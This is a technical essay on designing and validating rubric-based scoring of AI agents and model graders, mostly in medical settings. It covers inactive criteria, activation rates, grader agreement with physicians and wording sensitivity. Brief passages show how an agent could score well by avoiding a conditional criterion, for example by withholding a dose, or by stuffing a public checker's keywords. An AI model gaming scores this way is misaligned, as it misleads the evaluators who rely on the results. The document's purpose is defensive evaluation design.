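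A team that uses a model to select criteria should measure the model's recall, the share of applicable criteria it selects, before trusting the scores. Experts need to choose the criteria for a sample of runs without seeing the model's list. The sample should include plenty of rare triggers, because chest pain might come up only once in 100 random requests, and one case is too few to tell whether the model would usually catch it.

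## What happens to the score when a criterion does not apply?

A rubric needs a rule for the points attached to criteria that don't apply to a run. Suppose the refill agent's request goes through and the patient hasn't moved. Two criteria apply to every run and carry 5 points each, and the agent meets one of them. Two more are conditional, and neither applies here. One carries 10 points for telling the patient that a request failed, and the other carries 5 for confirming a new pharmacy's address.

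| Rule for inactive criteria | Score | Score if the grader wrongly activates the 10-point criterion and marks it unmet |
|---|---|---|
| Drop them | 5/10 = 0.50 | 5/20 = 0.25 |
| Count them as met | 20/25 = 0.80 | 10/25 = 0.40 |
| Count them as unmet | 5/25 = 0.20 | 5/25 = 0.20 |
| Give half credit | 12.5/25 = 0.50 | 7.5/25 = 0.30 |

The agent did the same work in every row. Counting inactive criteria as met gives it credit for problems that never arose. On a shared rubric with 100 equal criteria, 90 of them inactive, an agent that failed all 10 active criteria would score 0.90. Counting inactive criteria as unmet would limit even a perfect agent to 10/25 on this run. Half credit matches the first row only because this agent happened to earn half of its active points, whereas a perfect run would score 0.70.

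Dropping inactive criteria is usually the best of these rules, because the score then depends only on what the run tested. But the score is sensitive to mistakes about whether a criterion applies. In this example, wrongly activating one criterion halves the agent's score, whereas under the "unmet" rule the same mistake changes nothing. Failing to activate a criterion that does apply distorts the score just as much. If the request had failed and the agent had hidden the failure, the correct score would be 0.25, but a grader that overlooked the error message would give 0.50.

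Dropping criteria also gives more weight to the rest. Each 5-point criterion is a fifth of the full rubric but half of this run's score. *Rubrics Beyond Evaluation* (2026) describes a rubric-based training method that avoids this. The method deactivates criteria because their scores are unreliable, too few or nearly identical, not because they don't apply. An inactive criterion contributes zero, and the others keep their original weights. This works because the method compares each run with its group's average, so zero means the run is no better or worse than average, whereas in an ordinary total out of 25 points it would mean failing the criterion.

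Criteria with negative points mostly avoid the problem. Under the grading instructions in *LexRubric* (2026), a benchmark of legal tasks, the judge deducts points only if the answer contains the fault described. HealthBench's formula also leaves negative points out of the denominator. A team could therefore replace the 10-point criterion with a 10-point penalty for hiding a failed request, so that a failed request no longer changes the denominator. But an agent that handles a failed request well would then get no credit for it.

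### Autorubric's skip rule

Autorubric, an open-source program for grading with rubrics, by default leaves a criterion out of the calculation when the judge answers "cannot assess" instead of "met" or "unmet" (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026). Users can choose instead to count the criterion as zero, give partial credit or treat it as a failure.

The rule gives odd scores when no positive criterion applies. If the program drops every criterion, the score is 0, the same as for a reply that failed all of them. If only penalties remain, the score starts at 1 and falls with each one the reply incurs, so a reply that avoids them all scores 1. Reporting no score would be better in both cases.

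"Cannot assess" also isn't quite the same as "does not apply." Autorubric's standard instructions limit it to rare problems such as a missing attachment or garbled text. A judge that follows them closely may mark a criterion that doesn't apply as unmet. If the judge instead chooses "cannot assess" for a criterion that applies only when a pharmacy fails, the results won't show whether the pharmacy never failed or nobody saved its log. Rubric writers who need conditional criteria should therefore define "not applicable" themselves.

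Rao and Callison-Burch let a judge mark one criterion "not applicable" in a test with 100 chatbot conversations, which a language model had written and labeled. The criterion asks how specific the reply's recommendations are. It doesn't apply when the user's question calls for none, as with a request for a definition. According to the reference labels, it didn't apply in 9 conversations. The judge, Gemini 3 Flash, answered "not applicable" for 16. It was right about 6 of them, wrongly dropped the criterion in the other 10, and wrongly kept it in 3 more conversations.

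The judge and the labels agreed on 87 of the 100 conversations, but Cohen's kappa was only 0.41, and a judge that never answered "not applicable" would have agreed on 91. The labels seem fairly sound on this point, because a second round of annotation covered half of the conversations and both rounds marked the same three of those as "not applicable."

Wrongly dropping a criterion can change a score noticeably. The specificity criterion carries 6 of the rubric's 43 points. Suppose a vague reply earns 30 of the other 37 points and none for specificity. It should score 30/43, or 0.70, but if the judge drops the criterion, it scores 30/37, or 0.81. The accuracy figures for specificity don't include these errors, because they exclude all 19 conversations with a "not applicable" from either the judge or the labels. A developer could see from those figures that the judge grades specificity reasonably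 well and not learn that it often skips the criterion when it should grade it.

### A default score of 4 out of 5

PatientAgentBench scores every dimension in every conversation so that agents can be compared on the same basis. A dimension that the conversation hardly tests gets 4 out of 5 by default. Vatanparvar and colleagues wanted to reserve 5 for agents that notice and act on something subtle, without marking others down for an easy case. They never skip triage or safety, even when a request looks purely administrative, because such requests can hide a medical risk.

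That last point is a better reason to make the grader look at every dimension than to record a 4 for dimensions the conversation hardly tests. The pass mark is 3, so every default 4 counts as a pass. Suppose 40 of an agent's 100 conversations hardly test triage, and the agent passes half of the other 60. Its triage pass rate is 70%, although it passed only 50% of the conversations in which triage mattered.

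Defaults also pull every average toward 4. All ten models averaged below 4 on triage, from 2.55 to 3.77, so any default scores raised their averages and made the models look more alike. On task completion, all ten averaged above 4, so any default scores lowered their averages.

A grader's oversight is also hard to find afterward. If a patient asks to change her insurance details and mentions in passing that she has been fainting, a grader that misses the remark may give the agent the default 4 for triage when it deserves a 1, and that 4 looks the same as one given for good triage. Recording "hardly tested" next to each default score would keep the table of scores complete and let readers calculate the pass rate without the conversations marked this way.

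### Choosing the criteria before the model answers

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (October 2026) also drop criteria that don't apply, but they do so before any model receives the case. In *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care*, they tested 30 models on the records of 405 patients with nasopharyngeal carcinoma, a cancer of the upper throat. They divided each patient's care into up to six phases, from the first examinations to follow-up, which gave 941 cases.

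Three cancer specialists wrote reusable criterion templates, each with a rule for when it applies. A model helped fill in the templates from each patient's record, using only what doctors knew at that point in the patient's care, and the specialists reviewed the results. For example, one patient's record mentions cirrhosis, so the treatment rubric for that patient requires the model being evaluated to recognize that cirrhosis makes chemotherapy riskier. The process produced 17,688 criteria, about 19 per case.

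The study scores five dimensions separately, including the quality of the decision and the use of evidence. Within a dimension, $n$ applicable criteria share 100 points equally:

$$S = \min\left(100,\; \max\left(0,\; \frac{100}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} f_i\right)\right)$$

Here $f_i$ is 1 if the answer meets criterion $i$, 0.5 if it partly meets it, 0 if it omits the point and −0.5 if it gets the point wrong. Two of the dimensions, faithfulness to the record and safety, use only 1 and 0. Suppose a patient's case has four criteria for the quality of the decision, each worth 25 points. A model that meets one, partly meets another, omits a third and gets the fourth wrong earns 25 + 12.5 + 0 − 12.5 = 25 points.

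The patient's record determines which criteria apply, so all 30 models are scored on the same criteria for a given case. Neither a model's answer nor a judge's misreading of it can remove a criterion. This makes the scheme a good choice whenever the conditions that activate criteria are facts in the task.

The value of a criterion still varies from patient to patient. Getting one criterion wrong instead of right lowers the score by 37.5 points when there are four criteria and by 15 when there are ten. Cases average about five criteria for decision quality, so a single verdict typically changes that score by 20 points or more. These differences affect every model alike, but they make it hard to compare scores between patients or phases.

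The approach also can't cover events during an agent's run. Nobody can know from a patient's record whether the pharmacy's system will fail tomorrow. For a refill agent, the clinic could set the medical criteria in advance and leave only those about errors and delays to be activated later.

### When an agent can avoid the criterion

Dropping criteria that don't apply is most dangerous when the agent's own action determines whether they apply. Suppose a patient asks what dose of a drug to take, and every agent earns 10 out of 10 points on the criteria that always apply. Another 10 points depend on the dose being safe, but they count only if the agent states a dose. An agent that gives an unsafe dose scores 10/20. An agent that gives no dose scores 10/10, which is 100%, the same as a perfect answer that scores 20/20.

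The table shows the effect of adding an unconditional 10-point companion criterion, "gives the requested dose," and then a 10-point penalty for an unsafe dose.

| Agent's reply | Conditional safety criterion only | With "gives the requested dose" | With the penalty as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe dose | 20/20 = 1.00 | 30/30 = 1.00 | 30/30 = 1.00 |
| No dose | 10/10 = 1.00 | 10/20 = 0.50 | 10/20 = 0.50 |
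| Unsafe dose | 10/20 = 0.50 | 20/30 = 0.67 | 10/30 = 0.33 |

The companion criterion stops a response that gives no dose from earning full marks, but a response that gives an unsafe dose now scores higher than one that gives none. Few clinicians would accept that order. The penalty corrects it but counts the same fault twice, which is reasonable here because the fault is dangerous.

The cancer study's scoring factors rank the three replies correctly without a companion criterion or a penalty. If the safety criterion always applies, a missing dose earns 0 of its 10 points and a wrong dose earns −5. The replies then score 1.00, 0.50 and 0.25.

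Rubric writers should also allow for cases where an agent ought to withhold a dose. If the right dose depends on the patient's kidney function and her record has no test result, the agent should explain this and refer her to a doctor. A criterion that required a number would encourage the agent to guess. The criterion "Gives the requested dose, or explains what information is missing and who can supply it" covers both situations.

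The cancer study suggests how much a score could overstate an answer's quality if it ignored omissions. Across all 30 models, answers in the first phase of care omitted 33.4% of the required decisions, such as ordering a hepatitis B test, but got only 0.3% wrong. If Zhang and colleagues had dropped every criterion that an answer didn't address, a third of these criteria would have disappeared, and the answers would have met or partly met more than 99% of the rest. The rule would also have hidden most of the difference between GPT-5.1, which omitted 1.9% of these decisions, and the medical model Baichuan-M2-32B, which omitted 27.7%.

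The omissions also depended on how the researchers phrased the request. With the patient's information and the criteria held fixed, all 30 models scored lower on decision quality when asked a very general question, such as what to do next, than when asked about the specific task. The median drop was about 10 points. If the criteria had depended on what each answer mentioned, much of this drop would probably not have shown up in the scores.

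### Why averages stop being comparable

Agents can have different active sets even if none of them avoids anything. A method for training agents treats this as harmless. Gandhi, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *DRACO*, have a judge mark each criterion as pass, fail or not applicable for a whole trajectory. With $p$ passes and $f$ failures, the reward is

$$R = \frac{p - f}{p + f}$$

or 0 if no criterion applies. For example, a criterion about reading every page of a list doesn't apply to an agent that never opened one. The authors argue that runs with different active sets remain comparable because the formula divides by the number of verdicts the judge actually gave.

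Dividing puts the runs on the same scale, from −1 to 1, but it doesn't make them equally difficult. A run with two passes and no failures gets 1, while one with nine passes and one failure gets 0.8, even though the second run may have dealt with far more.

The reward still worked well in training. On AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate simulated apps, Qwen3.6-27B completed 85.3% of ordinary tasks after training, up from 69.4%. Code that the reward never used checked whether the tasks were completed, so the agent can't simply have learned to avoid criteria. This is good evidence that the reward favored better behavior, but ranking different agents fairly requires more than that.

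Suppose two equally good refill agents each handle 100 requests. Both earn 9 of the 10 points that always apply. Another 10 points apply only if the pharmacy's system fails, and both agents handle half of these failures correctly. By chance, the system fails 10 times for Agent A and 40 times for Agent B.

| Measure | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with a pharmacy failure | 10% | 40% |
| Score on criteria that always apply | 0.90 | 0.90 |
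| Share of failures handled correctly | 50% | 50% |
| Average if inactive criteria are dropped | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| Average if they count as met | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| Average if they count as unmet | 0.48 | 0.55 |

Agent A leads by 6 points if the evaluator drops inactive criteria, and Agent B leads by about 7 if the evaluator counts them as unmet. Neither lead is evidence about the agents. The top three rows describe the agents correctly without any rule for inactive criteria.

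Evaluators should publish each criterion's activation rate, the share of runs in which it applied, beside the average score. Readers can then see whether two agents faced similar situations. Large differences need an explanation. A difference in how often pharmacy failures occur may be luck, but if "the patient reports fainting" applies to 20% of one agent's runs and 5% of another's on the same simulated patients, the second agent probably isn't asking about fainting.

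The score on commonly active criteria compares two agents only on criteria that applied to both in the same task. This removes differences due to luck in which criteria applied, but it can also remove the most informative cases. The agent that never asks about fainting would lose no points, because the fainting criterion would be dropped for both agents. With ten agents, the criteria active for all of them may be few and easy. It is therefore best to compare agents in pairs and read the result alongside the activation rates.

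Readers also need to know how accurately the grader recognizes triggers, so the evaluator should report wrong drops and wrong activations separately, ideally for each important criterion. The Autorubric test showed that a single percentage isn't enough.

### Making the situation happen

If a criterion is rarely triggered, its score will be imprecise however carefully it is reported. An agent that handled five of ten pharmacy failures might have a true success rate anywhere between about 20% and 80%. To narrow that range, the evaluator can wait for more failures or cause them deliberately.

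*Online Agent-as-a-Judge* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) takes the second approach with characters in a life-simulation game. Its 32 criteria cover behavior such as giving emotional support and handling conflict. A judge marks each one as pass, fail or, if the run didn't contain enough evidence, "insufficient." The paper compares judges that only read the record of a game with a judge that joined the game as a family member and created the situations it needed, such as by asking another character to fetch a coffee.

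They report coverage separately from accuracy. Coverage here is the share of criteria on which the judge could give a pass or a fail.

| Judge | Coverage, all criteria | Coverage, conflict criteria | Agreement with human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the record | 56% | 19% | 33% |
| Searches the record with tools | 54% | 22% | 40% |
| Joins the game | 92% | 100% | 70% |

Agreement rises so much partly because an "insufficient" verdict counts as a mismatch whenever people had labeled the criterion pass or fail. A rough calculation suggests that when the judge with search tools did give a verdict, it was about as accurate as the judge in the game, so most of the improvement came from having enough evidence to reach a verdict. If the researchers had dropped the "insufficient" verdicts and published only an average score, readers couldn't have known that the first two judges had barely tested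 conflict.

A clinic can do the same in a simulation by making the pharmacy's system time out in the same 30 of, say, 100 test runs for every agent. The comparison then doesn't depend on which agent happens to face more failures. Scripted failures work better here than a judge that improvises, because the judge may make the test harder for one agent than for another.

Causing failures makes them more common in testing than in practice, so the overall average no longer predicts how the agent will do in ordinary use. The clinic can correct for this by weighting normal runs and runs with a failure by how often each occurs in practice. If an agent averages 0.90 on normal runs and 0.70 on runs with a failure, and the pharmacy's system fails for 2% of real requests, the agent's expected score is 0.98 × 0.90 + 0.02 × 0.70, or 0.896. The results should also list the 0.70 separately, because it barely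 affects the average.

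## How reliably can a model apply the rubric?

Every score depends on the grader's verdicts, and graders make mistakes. Autorubric's judge, for example, sometimes dropped a criterion it should have graded. A developer can't tell what to fix from a single agreement figure, because several things can change a score even when the agent's work stays the same. The table shows how to measure each one separately.

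| What varies | How to measure its effect |
|---|---|
| Grader model | Give the same saved replies and the same prompt to a different model |
| Grader's prompt | Keep the model and the criteria, and change the instructions around them |
| Repeated runs | Send the identical request several times |
| Wording of the criteria | Rephrase them without changing their meaning |
| Sampled tasks | Resample the tasks, as the bootstrap does |
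| Experts' judgment | Have several experts grade the same replies independently |

### How often do physicians agree with each other?

Disagreement between experts limits how closely any grader can match them. HealthBench tests its grader against a dataset of physicians' majority verdicts. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) analyzes the 60,896 individual verdicts in that dataset, which 186 physicians gave on 29,511 combinations of reply and criterion. Nearly every combination therefore has only two verdicts, so a "majority" usually means that both physicians agreed.

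Pairs of physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases. Physicians answered "met" 77% of the time, so two who guessed at that rate would disagree in 2 × 0.77 × 0.23, or 35%, of cases. Cohen's kappa between physicians is therefore roughly 1 − 0.225/0.354, or 0.36. When two physicians disagree, a grader can match only one of them, so even an ideal grader would match a randomly chosen physician in at most about 89% of cases.

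The disagreement was greatest on seeking context (30%) and lowest on expressing uncertainty (19%). These cases all use the 34 Consensus criteria, which OpenAI kept because physicians strongly agreed on them. Physicians can evidently agree that a criterion matters and still disagree about whether a reply meets it. The test also gives little evidence of how well the grader handles the tens of thousands of criteria that were each written for a single conversation.

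GPT-4.1 did well by this standard. According to Yang and colleagues' summary of OpenAI's results, it matched or beat the average physician's agreement in five of the seven themes, ranked in the top half of physicians in six, and was never in the bottom third. This is good evidence that GPT-4.1 can serve as an additional physician grader, but not that its verdicts are nearly always right, since the physicians themselves often disagree.

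*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) uses the comparison with physicians to set a pass mark for the grader. Three senior physicians judged every criterion independently. The researchers compared each of them with the shared verdict of the other two, and a fourth physician decided when those two disagreed. The grader passes if its macro F1 reaches the lower quartile of the physicians' values, or if its 95% confidence interval includes their mean. Stating the rule is good practice, but a small sample makes the second condition easier to meet because it widens the interval. All the replies came from one model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, so the grader could be less accurate on replies in another style.

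A model grader's agreement with doctors can also vary by criterion. *Prompting Strategies for Readability Alignment*, a study of AI answers to questions about eye problems, compares a model grader with a senior ophthalmologist and a resident. On accuracy, the model's kappa was 0.79 with the ophthalmologist and 0.75 with the resident, higher than the 0.66 between the two doctors. On completeness, the model's kappas were 0.44 and 0.47, lower than the doctors' 0.57. A developer could reasonably rely on this grader for accuracy but would want a doctor to check completeness.

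Rating scales make expert disagreement more visible. *Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)* (Cornelisse, Kousa et al., October 2026) describes a tool that clinicians helped design for grading health AI by hand. Fifteen clinicians used it to rate 250 outputs on ten domains, such as safety and empathy. They used a four-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree," with "not applicable" as a fifth option. Pairs of clinicians chose the same answer only 31% to 53% of the time, depending on the type of task.

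Agreement rose to between 59% and 80% when the researchers merged the two positive answers and the two negative ones. They conclude that much of the disagreement was about how strongly to agree or disagree. That is partly right, but having fewer options also leaves fewer ways to differ. In the worst case, two clinicians still disagreed in about four of every ten ratings on whether the output was good, bad or outside the domain's scope. A model trained to copy one of these clinicians would often disagree with another.

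### HealthBench with a different grader

Inspect Evals reran HealthBench with GPT-4o mini as the grader instead of GPT-4.1. Most runs used 250 conversations, but the runs for GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo used all 5,000.

| Dataset | Model | OpenAI's result | Replication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full set, score | o3 | 0.60 | 0.505 |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.52 | 0.466 |
| | o1 | 0.42 | 0.398 |
| | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.35 | 0.387 |
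| | GPT-4o | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.16 | 0.22 |
| Hard, score | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.19 | 0.243 |
| | o1 | 0.08 | 0.180 |
| | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.02 | 0.205 |
| Consensus, error rate | o1 | 0.08 | 0.201 |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.08 | 0.194 |
| | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.12 | 0.218 |

The largest gaps are too big to be sampling error if the conversations were sampled at random. o3's score is 0.095 lower than in OpenAI's paper, more than four times the standard error of 0.021, and o1's error rate on Consensus is more than twice the paper's. But the published commands only set a limit of 250 conversations, and if the first 250 in the file are unusual, the standard error doesn't account for that.

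The models may also have changed. Google had withdrawn the March 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, so Inspect Evals tested a later one. Inspect Evals ran its tests seven to nine months after OpenAI published its results, and a provider's default settings can change in that time. The scoring code also differs.

The pattern of the gaps still points to the grader. A stricter grader would lower every score, whereas GPT-4o mini gave lower scores to the models that did well in OpenAI's paper and higher scores to those that did badly. Random mistakes have this effect. If a grader reverses a share $f$ of verdicts at random, a true error rate $e$ becomes

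$$e' = e(1 - f) + (1 - e)f$$

With a grading mistake rate $f$ of 14%, error rates of 8% and 12% become 20% and 23%, close to the replication's figures on Consensus. An ordinary rate of grading mistakes would therefore be enough to explain those figures, though other explanations are possible.

Random grading mistakes also bring the scores of good and bad models closer together. o3 led GPT-3.5 Turbo by 0.44 in OpenAI's results and by about 0.29 in the replication. A developer who uses a cheap grader to compare two versions of an agent may therefore miss a real improvement.

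Inspect Evals kept GPT-4o mini as its grader because the model's agreement with physicians did not differ significantly from that of two other small models, GPT-5 nano and Claude Haiku 4.5. That comparison left out GPT-4.1, so it can't explain the difference from OpenAI's scores. Regrading the original replies with both GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 would explain it.

Yang and colleagues ran that kind of test when they checked Health-SCORE, their set of 29 shared criteria. GPT-5 answered HealthBench's health data tasks with and without Health-SCORE as guidance, and GPT-4.1 and o3 then graded the same replies on the physicians' criteria.

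| Axis | Gain from guidance, graded by GPT-4.1 | Gain from guidance, graded by o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.042 | 0.038 |
| Context awareness | 0.272 | 0.267 |
| Instruction following | 0.039 | 0.034 |
| Completeness | 0.020 | 0.026 |
| Communication | 0.110 | 0.121 |

The two graders' scores lead to the same conclusions and differ by at most 0.012 for the same set of replies, so the gains are unlikely to have come from a quirk of GPT-4.1. However, both graders are capable OpenAI models that could share a bias, and they could produce the same average while disagreeing on many individual criteria. Together with the replication, the result suggests that switching between two strong graders matters much less than switching to a weak one.

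### How sensitive are graders to wording?

Changing the grading prompt can affect how well the same model agrees with physicians. *Agreement Without Alignment* (Han and Kim, 2026) tested five recent models on the same HealthBench replies and criteria with several prompts. OpenAI's official grading prompt produced the lowest macro F1 against the physicians' judgments, 0.619. A prompt based on the plain annotation guideline scored 0.062 higher, and the best result, 0.689, came after a model had rewritten the criteria once. For comparison, a grader that always answered "met" would score around 0.45.

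These figures show that a developer can lose several points of agreement by copying a prompt tuned for another model. They don't measure OpenAI's own grader, because GPT-4.1 was not one of the five models and all five used minimal or low reasoning settings.

Repeated runs of the same request varied less predictably. Claude Haiku 4.5 almost never changed its verdict, because Han and Kim had turned off the randomness in its output. Disagreement between GPT-6 Luna's runs reached 0.246 on news summaries, which the models scored from 1 to 5.

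A stable grader can still be wrong. *JudgeSense* (2026) measures only stability, by giving judges 880 items under two differently worded versions of the same instruction. A judge that gets every item wrong in the same way under both versions scores a perfect 1.0. This is by design, to keep stability separate from correctness, but a developer who sees only the stability score could easily mistake it for accuracy.

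An accurate grader should also change its verdict when a criterion's meaning changes. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tests this on 1,000 HealthBench conversations. The researchers used a small model, Mistral-7B, to reverse the meaning of the criteria and left the replies unchanged. The verdict flipped in only 16.8% of pairs with replies from Gemma and 32.2% of pairs with replies from LLaMA.

This test is probably too harsh, because a good judge would always flip its verdict only if the reversed criterion were the exact opposite of the original. If the original is "Recommends seeing a doctor" and the reversed version is "Recommends not seeing a doctor," a reply that mentions no doctor fails both, so the verdict should stay the same. The researchers checked the pairs by hand, which may have removed some of these cases. Even so, a flip rate as low as 17% suggests that the judge often reacted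 to the reply in general rather than to the criterion.

Smaller edits to a rubric can also affect grading, especially when the rubric is long or vague. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026) tested GPT-4o mini as a grader with the original rubric, a paraphrase of it, and a version with the criteria in reverse order. Results tended to shift more with methods that simply put the rubric in the prompt than with the paper's own method, which first converts the rubric into a fixed specification and later adjusts the distribution of scores. The gap between the methods was smaller when the rubric was already short and clear.

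*Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) treats typos, extra line breaks and synonyms as noise that a reliable judge should ignore. It treats a reordered set of criteria or a reframed task as effectively a new measuring instrument, which needs its own test. By that rule, a team that rearranges its rubric should check its grader against experts again before comparing new scores with old ones.

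### RAND's comparison of five methods

If prompts matter, a more elaborate grading procedure might do better. Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, tested five procedures at RAND, a policy research organization:

- The single rubric method puts the whole expert rubric in one prompt and asks for one score.
- Metaprompting has a model rewrite and expand the rubric first.
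- List-of-items asks about each required item in a separate call, then adds up the yes-or-no verdicts.
- Criteria decomposition has a model split a descriptive rubric into a tree of smaller criteria, with weights tuned on artificial examples.
- DSPy, a program for optimizing prompts, rewrites the instructions to reduce errors on artificial examples.

The four benchmarks cover school essays, answers to specialized biology questions, an agent's attempts to order DNA, and chatbots' responses to harmful requests. The table gives GPT-4.1's average distance from the expert scores, as a percentage of each benchmark's scale.

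| Method | Essays | Biology | DNA orders | Harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single rubric | 13.4 | 12.0 | 3.8 | 9.8 |
| Metaprompting | 13.1 | 12.9 | 13.3 | 43.6 |
| List-of-items | – | 14.4 | 8.6 | – |
| Criteria decomposition | 13.6 | – | – | 23.5 |
| DSPy | 20.2 | 12.2 | 18.8 | 46.9 |

The single rubric was best or nearly best in every case and was also the cheapest. Dev and colleagues think that the optimized prompts fitted the artificial examples too closely and that metaprompting sometimes just added noise.

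These results do not necessarily contradict HealthBench's practice of grading one criterion at a time, because in criteria decomposition a model invented the small criteria from a general description, whereas HealthBench's physicians wrote theirs for each case. List-of-items is closer to HealthBench's method. It helped the smaller models on the biology questions, for which experts had listed up to 22 required items per answer. Claude 3.5 Haiku's error fell from 26.3% to 15.5%, and GPT-4o mini's from 17.5% to 14.8%. The errors of GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o rose slightly. With only 48 questions, most of these changes are within the margin of error, though Haiku's is large.

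Perhaps weaker models lose track of a long list, while stronger ones can handle it in one call. The study included no reasoning models, and its strongest graders are now well behind the best available, so a team using a current model should compare both methods on its own rubric.

### Model graders and clinicians in Rwanda

*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of 134 studies, reports moderate to strong agreement between model graders and medical experts in many settings, though agreement varies widely by task, rubric and model. *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a Rwandan study by Williams, Rutunda and colleagues, is among the more discouraging results.

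Community health workers in Rwanda submitted questions about their patients, and models and clinicians answered them. Six clinicians and five model graders scored roughly 3,000 answers on eleven criteria, each from 1 to 5. Williams and colleagues counted a model as equivalent to the clinicians on a criterion if there was at least a 95% probability that its expected score was within 0.2 points of theirs.

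| Grader | Criteria on which it matched clinicians |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 4 of 11 |
| MedGemma | 3 of 11 |
| GPT-5 | 2 of 11 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 of 11 |
| GPT-OSS | 0 of 11 |
| Best weighted panel | 5 of 11 |
| Panel with equal weights | 1 of 11 |

GPT-5 graded more harshly than the clinicians on eight criteria, and Gemini graded more leniently on eight. A hospital that switched graders could therefore see its chatbot's scores jump even if the chatbot hadn't changed.

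All five models failed at judging potential demographic bias. They gave almost every answer a perfect score, while the local clinicians saw bias in some of the answers. Averaging the scores of a panel of these models could not correct this, because they all made the same mistake.

The models were also more consistent than the clinicians. The average kappa was 0.90 between repeated runs of the same model and 0.53 between different models, compared with 0.32 between clinicians. Disagreement among clinicians limits how well a model can agree with them, but the average kappa between a model and a clinician was even lower, at 0.22. Testing only whether the models agreed with each other would have made them look like better graders than the clinicians.

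Length also affected the scores. For each standard step up in length, the odds of a higher rating rose by a factor of 1.2 for both clinicians and GPT-5, but by 2.6 for Claude and 3.4 for Gemini. The models penalized irrelevant content less than missing content, so a rubric that covers only completeness would tend to hide this weakness.

The models showed less self-preference than the clinicians did. Gemini's odds of giving a higher rating were 1.66 times as high for answers from its own model family, and GPT-5's were 1.23 times as high. MedGemma slightly disfavored its own family. The clinicians' odds were 2.65 times as high for answers by other clinicians. Some of that preference may be good judgment rather than bias, since a local clinician's answer can contain things that only other local clinicians appreciate.

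*Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* avoids self-preference by never letting a model grade answers from its own provider. It reports the average size of each grader's errors relative to the expert's scores, and also the average with plus and minus signs kept, which shows whether the grader is lenient or strict overall. GPT-5.4 was off by 10.2 percentage points on average, but its errors nearly canceled out, leaving it 1.1 points too strict overall. The other four graders were between 2.0 and 6.6 points too lenient overall.

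Its model graders had the most trouble with criteria that depend on native speakers' unstated knowledge. This fits the Rwandan result on demographic bias, and in both cases a more detailed rubric that states the local knowledge might help. But only one expert graded each Arabic answer, so some of the models' apparent errors may be the expert's.

The Rwandan findings don't show that HealthBench's grader is unreliable, because that grader answers yes-or-no questions about specific content, while the models in the Rwandan study rated broad qualities such as agreement with medical consensus. Williams and colleagues also gave the models a simple prompt with no Rwandan guidelines or worked examples. Even with the most expensive model, grading was about 75 times cheaper than human grading, which leaves plenty of money for improving it.

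### Which remedies work?

The evidence is strongest for yes-or-no criteria. Metwally and McDuff found higher agreement when using them than when using rating scales, and RubricsTree agreed with experts at a kappa of 0.787. In *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge*, a model sorted answers to surgical patients' questions into four clearly defined categories and agreed with physicians 93.1% of the time, with a kappa of 0.852. A narrow question with explicit categories seems to help even when it isn't yes-or-no.

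But a vague criterion is still vague when the answer must be yes or no. Han and Kim's five judges agreed only modestly on HealthBench, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.375. This measure works like kappa but allows any number of judges.

Grading one criterion per call also helps, because other criteria can't influence the verdict. Sunkavalli's halo test and the experiments by Huynh and colleagues (2026), which Han and Kim cite, both favor separate calls. RAND's results suggest that small models benefit most. Several calls to a small model may still cost less than one call to a strong model, though the strong model could be more accurate anyway.

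Panels of graders reduce errors only if the members make different ones. If each of $k$ graders has errors with variance $\sigma^2$, and the errors of any two graders have correlation $\rho$, the variance of the panel's average error is

$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1 - \rho}{k}\right)$$

At a correlation of 0.5, five graders reduce the variance by 40%, and adding more graders can't reduce it by more than half in total. The formula also leaves out leniency that all the graders share. The Rwandan panels show both limits. The best panel agreed with clinicians more than Claude alone did on only one criterion, and the panel with equal weights did worse than Claude.

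Han and Kim tested whether clearer criteria improve grading by having a model rewrite only those on which a panel of model judges disagreed most. On news summaries, agreement between the judges (alpha) rose by 0.069, but their agreement with human experts didn't measurably change. On HealthBench, even the agreement between judges stayed about the same. Rewriting can evidently lead models to share an interpretation that differs from the experts'. Finding disputed criteria is still useful, but an expert should decide what those criteria mean.

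Executable checks eliminate variation between runs. *ExecRubrics* (Dhole, Clarke and Agichtein, 2026) used language models to translate written criteria into Python programs, which then scored replies without a model. A program can include conditions that a plain checklist can't easily express. For example, if the user mentions a penicillin allergy, it can add points for recommending other antibiotics and deduct points for recommending amoxicillin without a warning.

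The table shows how often each method preferred the better of two replies. Each executable figure comes from the best of nine program versions on that benchmark.

| Method | HealthBench | Arguments | General chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, no rubric | 64% | 90% | 79% |
| Written criteria, graded by Qwen3-30B | 52% | 76% | 62% |
| Executable criteria | 53% | 91% | 75% |

The fastest programs ran about 192 times as fast as the Qwen judge. They did well on arguments and general chat but barely beat guessing on HealthBench, where the other program versions scored between 40% and 52%. The programs also checked only a few general criteria rather than the physicians' case-specific ones, which would have given them more definite facts to look for.

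It is hard to write code that detects whether a reply recommends urgent care, because the advice can be worded in so many ways. Han and Kim met a similar problem when they asked a model to pick out criteria that simple text checks could handle. It found none among 75, though it could choose from only four kinds of check, such as detecting repeated phrases or a cut-off ending. If the checking program is published, an agent can also learn to include its keywords without giving useful advice. Code is still better for checking facts in a database.

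Calibration on expert labels is the only one of these remedies that measures the grader's errors directly. Experts and the grader judge the same sample of replies. Let $a$ be the share of truly met criteria that the grader marks as met, and $b$ the share of unmet criteria that it also marks as met. If the grader marks a share $q$ of all criteria as met, the corrected share is

$$\hat{p} = \frac{q - b}{a - b}$$

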